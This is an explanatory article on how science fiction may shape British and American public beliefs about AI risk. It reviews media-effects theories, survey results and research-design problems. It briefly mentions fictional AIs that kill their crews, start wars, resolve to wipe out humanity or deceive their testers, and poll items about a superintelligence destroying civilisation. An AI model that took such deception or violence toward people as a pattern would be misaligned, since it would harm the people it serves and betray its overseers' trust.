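# How science fiction affects what the public believes about AI risk

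## How could a film change what people believe about AI risk?

Machines turning on their makers is one of science fiction's oldest plots. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers revolt. AI risk is the possibility that real artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers in communication, psychology and opinion polling have studied whether the fiction affects what the public believes about the risk.

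People who discuss this question usually make one of two claims. Some say that films such as *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity, have made the public more afraid of AI. This is the alarm effect, in which fiction raises concern about AI or the belief that it is dangerous. Others say that the same films have made the danger seem fanciful, so that a scientist who warns about advanced AI sounds like someone describing a film plot. This is the dismissal effect, in which fiction leads people to take warnings less seriously.

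Both claims could be true at once. A teenager who has never thought about AI may leave the cinema with a new fear, while an engineer who finds the film ridiculous may take later warnings about AI less seriously because they remind her of it. If a film made half its audience ten points more worried on a 100-point scale and the other half ten points less worried, the average change would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the film had no effect. Both effects could even occur in one person, who might come to think a robot army is possible in principle but dismiss a warning about software with no body because it looks nothing like the film.

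### What a film might change

Researchers study five outcomes, often under a single label such as "fear of AI" or "attitudes to AI". A film could change one without changing the others.

- How likely a person thinks it is that AI will cause harm.
- How worried the person feels. Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and lose sleep over it, or put it at one in three and feel nothing much.
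- How near the person thinks the harm is. *Terminator 2* (1991) dates the machines' nuclear attack to 1997, and a viewer who remembers that date may decide that such forecasts always come too early.
- Whether the person wants governments to regulate AI or ban some uses of it. Many reasons for wanting rules, such as lost jobs or surveillance, have nothing to do with killer robots. A person who fears catastrophe may also oppose a ban because a rival country might ignore it.
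- How far the person supports the development of AI in general.

Risk perception includes judgements about how likely a harm is, when it might happen and how bad it would be. A story about human extinction might have the most effect on the last of these, because it gives viewers a picture of an event they still think is improbable. If viewers want more regulation after a film, they don't necessarily think catastrophe has become more likely. Similarly, science-fiction fans who are enthusiastic about AI don't necessarily think it is safe.

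### What AI fiction contains

Fiction's effect on beliefs about AI must depend partly on how it portrays AI, and the familiar portrayals differ. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills members of the crew. Skynet, a computer network, starts the war in the *Terminator* films, and Ultron, a peacekeeping program in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), concludes that it should wipe out humanity. Other portrayals are more sympathetic. Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, wants to become more human, and the title character of Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) is a lonely robot that collects rubbish.

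For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with six critics and a writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan to collect 115 fictional AIs that first appeared between 1912 and 2019. Two experts scored each AI on a five-point scale from 0 to 1 for traits such as consciousness, language ability, human shape and friendliness to humans. A clustering algorithm sorted them into four groups: 46 human-like characters, 26 "buddies" (vehicles and equipment that work alongside a person), 25 networked systems that serve as social infrastructure, and 18 simple machines. It placed HAL 9000 with the buddies and Skynet with the infrastructure.

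Average friendliness was 0.84 for the human-like characters, 0.82 for the infrastructure, 0.58 for the machines and 0.56 for the buddies. The overall average, weighted by group size, was about 0.73. Skynet, the usual example of hostile AI, belongs to a group whose members are mostly friendly, and these scores don't suggest that the genre portrays AI as uniformly hostile.

The list is a poor guide to what audiences have seen. The critics chose AIs for diversity, impact and uniqueness, and kept only the original where several were alike, so Skynet and all its imitators would count once. Of the 115 AIs, 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films, and all but a handful came from Japan or the United States, a bias the team acknowledges. An AI can also do harm without being hostile. Osawa and colleagues note that the simple machines often damage society because they are inflexible, and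 that the buddies sometimes run out of control because their human orders conflict. People who mostly watch blockbusters may well have seen a larger share of threatening AIs, but no one can work out that share from this list.

### Cultivation: years of viewing

Cultivation is the theory that long-term viewing of a medium brings people's beliefs closer to what it usually portrays. George Gerbner and Larry Gross put it forward in 1976 in *Living with Television*, and restated it with three colleagues in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's handbook *Media Effects* (2002). Researchers first code large samples of programmes to find recurring patterns. They then ask people about the real world and compare heavy viewers with light viewers of similar age, sex, education and income. If the heavy viewers lean towards the "television answer", the gap between the groups is called the cultivation differential.

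The classic case is television violence. Over three decades of coding programs, researchers found that at least half of characters encountered violence each week, whereas according to American crime statistics, under 1% of the population were victims of criminal violence in a year. Heavy viewers gave higher estimates of how many real people are involved in violence, and they more often agreed that most people cannot be trusted. Abdallah and Jöckel count this "mean world effect" among the field's signature findings.

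The link between television viewing and belief is small and uneven. In American survey data from 1980, 1983 and 1986, among people with some college education, 43% of heavy viewers scored high on an index of mistrust, against 28% of light viewers. Among people who had not been to college, the figure was 53% for both groups. Across hundreds of studies, the typical correlation between viewing and belief is about .10, so viewing accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in people's beliefs. Gerbner and colleagues reply that the comparison understates television's influence, because even light viewers may watch several hours a day and live in the same culture, and that a slight shift across a whole population can tip an election. Both points are fair, but an influence of this size could hardly turn an unconcerned public into a frightened one by itself.

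The original theory makes no prediction about someone who has watched *The Terminator* once, because it concerns exposure to "the entire system of messages, in the aggregate". Gerbner and colleagues criticised researchers who credited effects to particular genres, because people who watch more of one kind of programme mostly watch more of every kind. Other researchers have since applied the theory to single genres, though Abdallah and Jöckel say that genre-specific effects are still debated. If the theory does apply to single genres, the beliefs of a devoted science fiction viewer should drift towards the genre's usual portrayal of AI. People who mostly watch films with AIs like Skynet and Ultron should become more alarmed, while people whose viewing resembles the list of 115 should feel warmer towards AI. If the portrayals are evenly mixed, heavy and light viewers should not differ.

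In cultivation theory, Gerbner and colleagues argue, viewers absorb television's "facts" whether or not they claim to believe them, so knowing that Skynet is invented should not protect them from a film's influence. Their chapter also cites a 1997 study in which heavy viewers were more fearful about specific environmental problems than light viewers, but knew less about the environment and did less about it. Concern and action can therefore be separate outcomes, and people frightened by films about AI might not demand any policy.

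### Transportation: one absorbing story

A single film matters far more in the theory of narrative transportation, which Green and Brock (2000) proposed in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* to explain how stories can change beliefs. Transportation is absorption in a story, combining mental imagery, emotion and focused attention. In their first experiment, with 97 participants, those who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to what it implied and judged its protagonists more favourably.

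Researchers propose that a viewer who is picturing a film's events and fearing for the heroine has little attention or desire left to object, and so doesn't scrutinize the story's assumptions as they would those of a lecture on the same subject. Green and Appel (2024), in a review of this research, list reduced resistance to persuasion among the possible results of transportation, or absorption in a story, and describe people as changed "at least temporarily". People seem to become about as absorbed in a story whether it is labeled fact or fiction.

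On this theory, a viewer absorbed in *Terminator* should become more willing to believe that a military AI could escape control, while one who is bored or laughs at the special effects should not change. The effect also depends on the plot, since the theory concerns beliefs consistent with the particular story. In *Terminator 2* a reprogrammed killer robot protects the boy hero, and if absorption makes people fonder of protagonists, the film could leave viewers warmer towards at least one machine. The theory also gives no reason to expect a vivid story about 2029 to affect views on this year's legislation, unless the story itself implies such a view.

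People differ in how easily stories absorb them, so part of the link between absorption and belief may reflect differences between people rather than an effect of the story. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study in which 152 undergraduates read about a gay man at a fraternity reunion, found that readers who were more absorbed in the story also tended to find it more realistic. Viewers who find killer robots absurd may therefore never become as absorbed as transportation theory requires. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that exposure to conspiracist fiction did not produce the persuasion the theory predicts. Such fiction is a fairly close parallel to AI films, since both ask an audience to entertain a hidden, large-scale threat.

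### Vivid examples that come easily to mind

Most people have no statistics for estimating the chance that AI will turn on humanity, so they may judge by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. L. J. Shrum used it to explain cultivation, the effect of long-term television viewing on people's beliefs, and Gerbner and colleagues discuss his account in their chapter for Bryant and Zillmann. Heavy viewers have many television images to draw on. In most of Shrum's studies they answered faster, in the direction that cultivation predicts, and he took the speed as a sign that the answers were easier to recall. He also argued that people don't normally consider where their information came from when they make these judgements. If he is right, television may strengthen attitudes without changing their direction.

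So a *Terminator* viewer who is asked how likely a machine uprising is thinks of Skynet and gives a higher estimate than someone with no such example to recall. This effect should be strongest soon after viewing, or when an interviewer has just asked about films, a form of priming (bringing something to mind just before a question). It should fade when the person considers where the image came from, or when other examples come to mind more easily, as they do for anyone who uses a chatbot every day. Availability most directly affects estimates of likelihood. It gives no particular reason to expect a change in support for AI research, and it strengthens existing worries more readily than it creates new ones.

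### Prototypes: fiction that shows a technology working

David Kirby, who studies science in cinema, pointed out that a film can show a large audience a working prototype of a technology that does not yet exist, used by characters who need it. This can persuade people that the invention is necessary, benign and feasible. Kirby's examples include the gesture-controlled screens of *Minority Report* (2002) and the virtual reality of *The Lawnmower Man* (1992). He argues that *The Lawnmower Man* created enthusiasm for real virtual reality even though it is a horror film.

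This theory makes the least intuitive prediction, that people who watch *The Terminator* will believe more strongly that thinking machines are possible, perhaps soon, and will be more excited about building them. Their general support for the technology could rise while their worry stays the same. The theory predicts little effect where the technology is already in everyday use, because people already know it is possible.

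Much of the evidence for prototypes concerns people who build things. Osawa and colleagues mention that the makers of the Roomba vacuum cleaner named their company iRobot after Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, and that Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, credits several science-fiction novels. Inventors who already loved the genre are an unusual audience, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about other people's.

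### Where dismissal would come from

None of these theories was meant to explain ridicule, so they need a further step to account for the dismissal effect. Listeners may associate a warning with science fiction and give it only as much credence as they would give a film. Or, if the AI that comes most easily to mind is a metal skeleton with a gun, a warning about software that runs power grids or writes code may seem to be about something else. Osawa and colleagues make the related argument that worries drawn from human-like characters are the wrong metaphor for AI that operates as infrastructure.

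A film's effect should appear when a person hears a warning about AI, and most strongly when the warning resembles a famous plot. A survey that only measures how dangerous people think AI is could miss it. Wright (2022), who summarised the Osawa study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute under the same title, writes that he often begins talks by steering the definition of AI away from killer robots and Skynet and towards everyday systems such as recommendation algorithms. This shows that one speaker expects the films to interfere with his talks, but not whether his listeners arrive frightened, amused or merely thinking of the wrong kind of machine.

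## What have surveys of British hopes and fears about AI found?

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in the UK about eight ideas that recur in stories about intelligent machines, including the idea that computers might become more powerful than humans. They recorded in detail which ideas people had heard, how they felt about them and whether they believed them. The survey is much weaker evidence about the effect of films, because the team did not ask respondents what they had watched.

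### Eight hopes and fears

Cave and Dihal had already described the eight ideas in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They argued that English-language Western stories about AI contain four basic hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will keep them alive and healthy, but fear becoming more machine than human in the process. They hope to escape drudgery, but fear losing their jobs. They hope for perfect company, but fear that humans will stop wanting to be with each other. They hope for powerful weapons to protect all this, but fear that the power will turn on them, as it does in *The Terminator*.

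Cave and colleagues invited everyone on an online panel of over 20,000 people, which the market research agency GfK managed for the BBC. Roughly one in twenty completed the survey, and the team weighted their answers to match the UK population. Respondents owned phones and computers at typical British rates, which suggests they weren't all technology enthusiasts, but people who volunteer for a survey may still differ from those who ignore it. The paper gives no fieldwork date, but it was published in 2019, so everyone answered well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

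The team first asked whether people had heard of AI, and 85% had, 11% had not and 4% did not know. Only the 85%, about 916 people, went on to the later questions, so the percentages below probably describe them rather than the whole sample. They described AI in their own words, read a short definition and then saw the eight ideas in random order.

Respondents answered four questions about each idea: whether they had heard it in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), how likely it was to come true, and whether it would affect them personally in their lifetime. The team counted scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" or "unlikely" and scores of 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely". The survey therefore measured worry, likelihood and timing separately, which is rare in polls about AI. However, concern and excitement were opposite ends of one scale,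 so someone who felt both strongly would have had to choose a number in the middle.

| Idea (shortened) | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence: machines replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
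| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality: medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

Six of the eight ideas worried more people than they excited, including the perfect friend and the stronger military, which Cave and Dihal had classed as hopes. The 51% figure for obsolescence does not measure how many people feared losing their jobs, because the item's wording also covered relationships and socialising. It therefore overlapped with the alienation item, which Cave and colleagues put down to an oversight.

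### The uprising item

The survey statement closest to a *Terminator* plot was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Cave and colleagues call this idea "uprising", but the statement doesn't mention rebellion, weapons or death. Someone could find it likely by thinking of computers that outperform people at trading shares or reading medical scans, without imagining a war. The statement probably measures a broader worry than the one in the films.

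Of those who answered, 44% had heard the idea. Forty-five per cent were concerned about it, 7% were excited, and nearly half were in the middle of the scale. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true, 16% thought it unlikely, and more than half gave a middling answer. About a fifth of each age group expected to feel the effects in their own lifetime: 20% of people aged 16 to 34, 23% of those aged 35 to 54 and 21% of those aged 55 or over.

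More people were concerned about a machine takeover (45%) than thought it likely (30%), so at least a third of the concerned people did not call it likely. The 30% figure is therefore the better measure of how many people expect a takeover.

Cave and colleagues overstate some of these results. They write that "most respondents" thought four of the ideas, including the uprising, were likely to come true, but the figures for those four are 48%, 42%, 35% and 30%. None is a majority, though more people called these ideas likely than unlikely. They also conclude that in some parts of the world a majority of people see downsides even in utopian portrayals of AI, although no more than 34% of respondents were concerned about any of the four hopes.

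The paper also contains smaller errors. The team writes that it describes results with a p-value "of 0.05 or higher", but the next sentences show that it meant "or lower". A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if no real difference existed, so a low value counts as evidence. The average scores printed beside the percentages also look doubtful. The team gives immortality an average of 7 out of 10, but with 25% of people excited and 21% concerned, the average could be at most 6.9, and only if every excited person chose 10, every concerned person chose 3 and everyone else chose 7. The percentages are safer to quote than the averages or the prose.

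Men were more likely than women to have heard of the uprising idea (48.0% against 39.3%), and people with more education and income were more likely to have heard of it than people with less (47.1% against 38.7%). Cave and colleagues suggest that men know the idea better because science fiction has mostly targeted adolescent boys. The class difference surprised them, since tabloid newspapers often illustrate even harmless AI stories with the T-800, the robot from the *Terminator* films. The survey can't test whether films or newspapers had these effects because it didn't ask about either.

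Across the eight ideas, the share of people who had heard an idea was almost unrelated to the share concerned by it (the correlation works out at about .03). Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI's company, but 51% were concerned about it, while 53% had heard that AI would make life easier and only 13% were concerned. This is not what we would expect if familiar stories made people afraid, since the best-known ideas would then be the most worrying. The share who had heard an idea was closely related to the share who thought it likely, with a correlation of about .82.

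The second figure fits the theory that ideas which come easily to mind seem more probable, but it compares eight ideas, not people who had and hadn't heard of them. A simpler explanation is that people may well hear modest predictions more often and also find them easier to believe. Cave and colleagues point out that they worded some ideas as gradual changes, such as an easier life, and others as extremes, such as living forever. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to check whether the 44% who had heard of the uprising idea worried about it more, or thought it more likely, than the rest. They had the data to do this but don't report the comparison.

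### Where the ideas came from

Whether a person recognises an idea is also a poor measure of how much AI fiction they have seen or read. Someone who heard a scientist's warning on the radio, read a newspaper column or heard a colleague joke about robots would truthfully say that they had heard the uprising idea "in the media or in conversation", even if they had never seen a film about it. Someone who had watched *The Terminator* five times might answer no, if they thought of "the media" as the news or didn't think the film was about AI. A yes also counts the same whether the person came across the idea once or every week.

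The survey's closest evidence on fiction comes from a different question, in which the team asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 descriptions, 14 (about 2%) mentioned fiction. Six of these named *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's 2001 film about a robot boy, whose title is the phrase respondents had to explain. Two named *The Terminator* and two *Star Trek*, while *I, Robot* and *Star Wars* had one mention each.

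Two people out of 622 is hard to reconcile with the claim that *The Terminator* supplies the public's picture of AI. It doesn't show that the film had no influence, because the question asked people to describe AI, not to say where their ideas came from. A person might define AI as a computer that learns and still be uneasy because of a film, and if L. J. Shrum is right, people seldom consider where their impressions come from. Some Americans also name films when researchers ask them open questions. Cave and colleagues consider fourteen mentions too few to draw conclusions from.

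Robots came up far more often, in 156 of the descriptions, or 25%. Cave and colleagues think films are partly responsible, since fiction often gives AI a body, but they also note that the fields of robotics and AI overlap. They worry that a public that pictures armed robots may overlook problems such as biased algorithms. Mentioning robots is not a sign of fear, though. Around 48 people (7.7%) expressed anxiety unprompted, 36 of them with a short answer such as "creepy" or "scary", and Cave and colleagues don't say how many of the 48 were thinking of robots. The phrase "scary robots" in the paper's title came from one person's answer.

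Cave and colleagues do not claim that fiction caused any of this. They recommend asking people which stories gave them their ideas, and ask whether fictional portrayals influence a broader segment of the public.

### British polls that bring in science fiction

The IT company SQS polled 2,000 British adults aged 18 to 65 in 2017, and 62% thought it likely or very likely that robots would malfunction and kill humans, according to IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?* SQS attributed this to programmes and films such as *Westworld*, *Humans* and *I, Robot*. But SQS first reminded respondents that films and TV series portray intelligent robots that kill people, then asked how far away the technology in those films was. This priming makes the result nearly useless as evidence of what people believed beforehand. SQS also did not measure what respondents had watched, so it could not compare those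 who had watched *Westworld* with those who had not.

The question also asked about distance in time, but IBTimes UK reports the answers as likelihoods, so it isn't clear what people thought they were answering. The figure rose to 72% among people who said they understood AI and were interested in it, so they were not calmer about the subject. IBTimes UK also reminded readers of Elon Musk's warning that recklessly developing AI is like "summoning the demon", so people can come across the same fear in the news.

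The polling company Public First came much closer to testing the link. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports its survey of 2,003 UK adults, carried out between 8 and 14 March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's release. Offered a list of feelings about AI, 46% chose curiosity and 17% said they were scared. Asked about dangers over the next fifty years, 49% were worried about AI, compared with 83% about a major international war and 77% about climate change. Asked about the most important risks from advanced AI, 49% chose unemployment, 39% more dangerous military robots, 29% an AI that tries to take over or destroy civilisation, and 29% misinformation.

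Public First also asked people to estimate the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years. About half put it below 1 in 100, while 21% of all respondents, or 27% of those who gave an opinion, put it at 10% or more. Among those who thought extinction highly unlikely, only 12% said it was because advanced AI would not arrive in the next century, while 61% said something else was more likely to destroy civilisation first. So most of the doubters weren't dismissing advanced AI as a fantasy, though a dismissal effect could matter even if only a few people did.

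Dupont and colleagues divided respondents by how familiar they were with science fiction, but they report the result for only one policy question. Overall, 62% supported a new regulator for AI, with a majority in every group by age, politics, familiarity with science fiction and estimate of the extinction risk. This doesn't show whether science-fiction fans were more supportive than others, because support could have been 55% among fans and 70% among everyone else, or the reverse. It also doesn't show whether fans thought AI more dangerous, since most people who thought extinction very unlikely wanted a regulator too.

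The American version of the poll gives an idea of how Public First measured familiarity with science fiction. Between 8 and 19 March 2023, Public First (2023) asked 2,052 US adults which leisure activities they did regularly and which of eleven films they had watched. Of these adults, 61% had seen *The Terminator*, 53% *The Matrix*, 42% *WALL-E*, 30% *2001* and 9% *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about an android that deceives the man testing it. British viewers may differ. Men were more likely than women to watch science-fiction films regularly (46% against 28%). Among people aged 45 to 54, 76% had seen *The Terminator*, compared with 46% of those aged 18 to 24, though 71% of the younger group had seen *WALL-E*. If *Terminator* viewers were more worried about AI, their age could be the reason.

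A year later, before the prime minister called the 2024 general election, Public First polled British adults again. In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) write that people have been "inundated" with stories of AI going wrong since writers first imagined it, so it is perhaps no surprise that respondents knew of many risks. They offer no data for this explanation, and it fits their own results poorly. The risk people knew best was unemployment, which most famous AI films are not about. But when asked about a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than any human, 38% thought it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation, as in the classic science fiction plot. 24% put the chance of it causing human extinction within a century above 10%. The similar figure for 2023 was 21%, but that question concerned "advanced AI", so the difference may come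 from the wording.

No British poll seems to have published a comparison of how dangerous AI seems to people who have seen more AI fiction and to otherwise similar people who have seen less. That comparison matters most for the argument about films.

### Levels of concern before and after ChatGPT

Concern about AI was common in Britain before anyone could talk to a chatbot like ChatGPT. In 2016 the British Science Association, a charity that promotes public engagement with science, found that more than a third of people saw AI as a threat to humanity (Business Insider, *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity*). Many respondents had little to go on beyond what they had read, heard or watched. Even in April 2019, when BEIS, the government department then responsible for business, surveyed 2,467 people in Great Britain for its *AI PR survey*, only 12% said they knew a lot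 about AI and 7% had never heard of it.

By 2023 the share of people who had heard of AI had risen to 95%, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The tide is changing* (2023), which reports on the government's tracker survey. Many had also used it. NatCen's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, notes that people now interact with AI directly and relates their views of it to political orientation. People who ask a chatbot for advice every week have first-hand evidence about AI that the respondents to *Scary Robots* lacked, so the 2019 results may overstate or understate what fiction contributes to opinion today.

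The best evidence on how concern has changed comes from researchers who asked the public the same questions twice. For *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024. They drew the sample from a panel whose members had been chosen at random, and 62% of those invited took part, a far higher response rate than that of *Scary Robots*. In 2022/23, respondents judged that the benefits outweighed the concerns for five of six uses of AI, but two years later they did so for only three. The share concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%.

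Old films are unlikely to explain this rise, because *The Terminator* was as available in 2022 as in 2024. The worries people named were also far from its plot. They included excessive reliance on technology over professional judgement, errors, and decisions nobody could explain. Two-thirds of respondents said they had already encountered harms from AI at least a few times, most often false information, financial fraud and deepfakes. However, the survey covered eight specific uses, from cancer scans to driverless cars, and a question about cancer scans cannot detect a fear of machines taking over the world. Measuring whether such fears had grown would require asking the same question about them in repeated surveys.

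## What would it take to show that films change beliefs?

British polls have not compared the beliefs of people who have seen many AI films with those of people who have seen few. If a poll did, and found that the frequent viewers worried more about AI, it would not yet show that the films caused the worry. *The problem of causality in cultivation research* (Rossmann and Brosius, 2004) repeats four conditions that the communication researcher W. James Potter set for a claim of cause and effect. Viewing and belief must be correlated, the correlation must be in the direction that the content predicts, the viewing must come before the belief, and the researcher must rule out other causes. The poll would meet only the first two.

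### Why viewers differ from non-viewers

People choose what they watch, so viewers and non-viewers differ before any film has had an effect. Because of this self-selection, a pollster can mistake reverse causation, in which the belief leads to the viewing, for an effect of the film. Rossmann and Brosius give the example of people who watch more television because they are afraid of the outside world and go out less. Someone already anxious about AI might seek out films about it, or might avoid them.

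A third factor can also influence both viewing and belief, a problem called confounding. Rossmann and Brosius give age as an example, since older people tend to be more anxious, spend more time at home and watch more television. Age could also confound comparisons between Americans who have and haven't seen *The Terminator*, because the two groups differ in age.

Confounding can hide an effect as well as create a false one. In a hypothetical population, AI films really do raise worry, and someone whose viewing is one standard deviation above average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people vary) becomes 0.09 standard deviations more worried. Technology enthusiasts also watch more of these films, with a correlation of 0.3 between enthusiasm and viewing, and each standard deviation of enthusiasm lowers worry by 0.3 standard deviations. So a person whose viewing is one standard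 deviation above average is typically 0.3 standard deviations more enthusiastic, which makes them 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations less worried. The two influences cancel, and a pollster would find zero correlation between viewing and worry. If the films had no effect, the pollster would find a correlation of −0.09 and might wrongly conclude that science fiction reassures people.

The usual remedy is to measure enthusiasm as well and compare people who are equally enthusiastic. In the invented population this would recover the true 0.09, but only if the survey measured enthusiasm perfectly. If half the variation in the enthusiasm scores were random error, the pollster would get about 0.04. If the films had no effect, the same faulty control would produce a false result of about −0.05. A result that small would usually not be statistically significant in a survey of 500 people, but it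 almost always would be in a survey of 10,000. In simulations, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false positives were most common when samples were large and measurement was moderately reliable, with error rates close to 100% in some cases. When a researcher writes that a link "remained after controlling for" interest in technology, it matters how well the survey measured that interest.

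### Measuring what people have watched

Researchers usually learn what people have watched by asking them, and the answers can be far off. *Cultivation Theory and Research* (Potter, 1994) reviewed the studies behind cultivation theory and found that all of them relied on viewers' own reports rather than direct observation. *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (Prior, 2009) compared survey answers about news viewing with Nielsen's audience estimates, which don't rely on self-reports, and found severe overreporting. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) compared people's reports of their digital media use, mostly on phones and social media, with automatic logs. Across 44 studies and about 52,000 people, the correlation was only 0.38. The average report fell within 5% of the logged average in just 3 of 49 comparisons.

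People can probably remember films more easily than phone use, which Parry and colleagues think is hard to recall because it is frequent and mixed up with everything else people do. A trip to the cinema is a separate event, though someone who half-watched *The Matrix* on television in 2004 may not be sure whether to count it. *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use* (Long, 2025) cites research showing that people report their behaviour more accurately when a survey breaks it into parts. This favours asking about named films, as Public First did with a list of eleven in its survey of Americans, over asking how much science fiction someone watches. Some evidence also suggests that people can report one type of content well. In *Assessing the reliability and validity of television and game violence exposure measures*, 238 adolescents answered surveys and filled in media diaries, and all three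 ways of asking about violent games proved reliable and valid.

Random errors in survey answers usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two questions' reliabilities. If the question about viewing has a reliability of 0.5 and the question about beliefs 0.8, a true correlation of 0.15 appears as 0.15 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.095. A pollster would need about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, but about 870 for 0.095. Michael Scharkow combined 33 panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, and estimated the reliability of media exposure questions at 0.69, according to Zeppelin University's *Neue Publikation in der Communication Methods and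 Measures* (2019). If the viewing question had that reliability and the belief question stayed at 0.8, a true correlation of 0.15 would appear as about 0.11.

Random error in how people report their science-fiction viewing may make its correlation with worry look weaker than it is. Long points out that people can still be compared if they overreport consistently, but that errors related to the other variables in the study would do more damage. If people who are frightened of AI remember AI films better, or count more films as being about AI, a survey will show a positive correlation even if the films caused none of that fear.

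The way researchers group viewers can also change the answer. Potter found that they divided "light" from "heavy" viewers at different points, sometimes within one article. A person who watched three hours of television a day was a heavy viewer in one study and a medium viewer in another. George Gerbner's team replied that the terms were only relative. Potter's objection was that the link between viewing and belief is not a straight line, so moving the boundary can create or remove a difference between groups. He recommended plotting the whole relationship.

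Ogles and Sparks asked the same people how afraid they were of 16 crimes and how likely they were to become victims. On average, almost 80% of the variation in fear was unrelated to perceived likelihood, and the fear questions gave stronger evidence of cultivation. A researcher who asks only how scary AI is could therefore find that films have a large effect but learn little about whether anyone expects a disaster.

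Deciding what a film teaches is also hard. Potter noted that viewers of violent television might conclude that the world is peaceful, because the criminals they see usually end up dead or in prison. In *Terminator 2* the heroes destroy the research that would have led to Skynet. One viewer may learn that AI is deadly and another that people can stop it in time. If researchers don't say in advance how they expect the film to change viewers' answers, they can count almost any change as an effect.

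### When everyone already knows the film

A person who has never seen *The Terminator* can still know the plot from jokes, newspaper pictures and friends. McGraw Hill's textbook page *Cultivation Analysis* quotes Potter's point that someone who watches very little television may pick up its messages in conversation. Once a film's ideas have reached nearly everyone, there is no unexposed group left to use as a control.

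Surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers are a weak test of the popular claim that *The Terminator* frightened the public as a whole. If the film and everything it inspired raised worry about AI by ten points on a 100-point scale, both among people who saw it and among people who only heard about it, and watching it added two more points, such a survey would detect only the two-point difference.

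People who have never seen a science fiction film about AI make a poor comparison group because they differ from viewers in other ways too. Rossmann and Brosius make this point about the few households without television. Someone who has never come across a killer robot in fiction probably has an unusual upbringing, age or set of interests, any of which could affect their view of AI. A researcher could instead study a country or community that the films never reached, but Rossmann and Brosius question how far the results would apply elsewhere.

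### One-off surveys and panels

A one-off survey can show whether viewing and belief are correlated, and in which groups. If a large survey measured viewing well, controlled for age and interest in technology, and found no link, that would be fair evidence against a strong effect of watching more films. It would not be evidence against films having influenced everyone, including people who rarely watch them, through ideas that have spread across the culture. If the survey did find a link, it could not show whether the viewing came before the beliefs.

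A panel survey helps show whether viewing or belief came first. Researchers ask the same people about both at two dates, then check whether early viewing predicts later beliefs better than early beliefs predict later viewing. Gerbner and three colleagues did this in 1980 and concluded that television had an independent effect on attitudes. Rossmann and Brosius point out that the link from early beliefs to later viewing was stronger, which the team had ignored. By the logic of the method, this suggested that attitudes influenced viewing.

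Panel researchers can also compare each person with their own earlier answers. This controls for anything about a person that stays the same, such as a lifelong enthusiasm for gadgets, without anyone having to measure it. But it only works if people's viewing changes. In Scharkow's analysis, the stability of media use between interviews was 0.90 after correction for measurement error, so earlier viewing accounted for 0.9², or 81%, of the real differences in later viewing. That leaves 19% to study. Long thinks such stability estimates may be too high. The usual model assumes that only a person's viewing at the previous interview affects their viewing now. If that is wrong, the model counts some real change as measurement error. In his example, the same data imply a stability of 0.92 if the questions have a reliability of 0.70, but 0.72 if the reliability is 0.90. The share of variation left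 to study is about 15% in the first case and 48% in the second.

The problem is worse for old films, because a person can see *The Terminator* for the first time only once, and most adults who ever will have already done so. So panels are most useful for new films and young viewers. They also can't rule out some other change in a person's life that affects viewing and belief at the same time. Someone who takes a job at a software company may watch *Ex Machina* with new colleagues and hear them worry about AI in the same month.

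### Randomised viewing

Researchers can remove self-selection by deciding at random who watches what. With enough participants, the groups will have similar mixes of enthusiasts, worriers and film fans, so a difference afterwards comes from the film or from luck. Random assignment is the only design here that meets all four of Potter's conditions without relying on statistical controls.

The comparison group needs to watch a film too. If one group watches *The Terminator* and the other watches nothing, the first may feel more anxious just because the film is violent. An equally tense thriller without AI is a better comparison. The two films would still differ in their actors, endings and much else, so a careful team would use several films of each kind.

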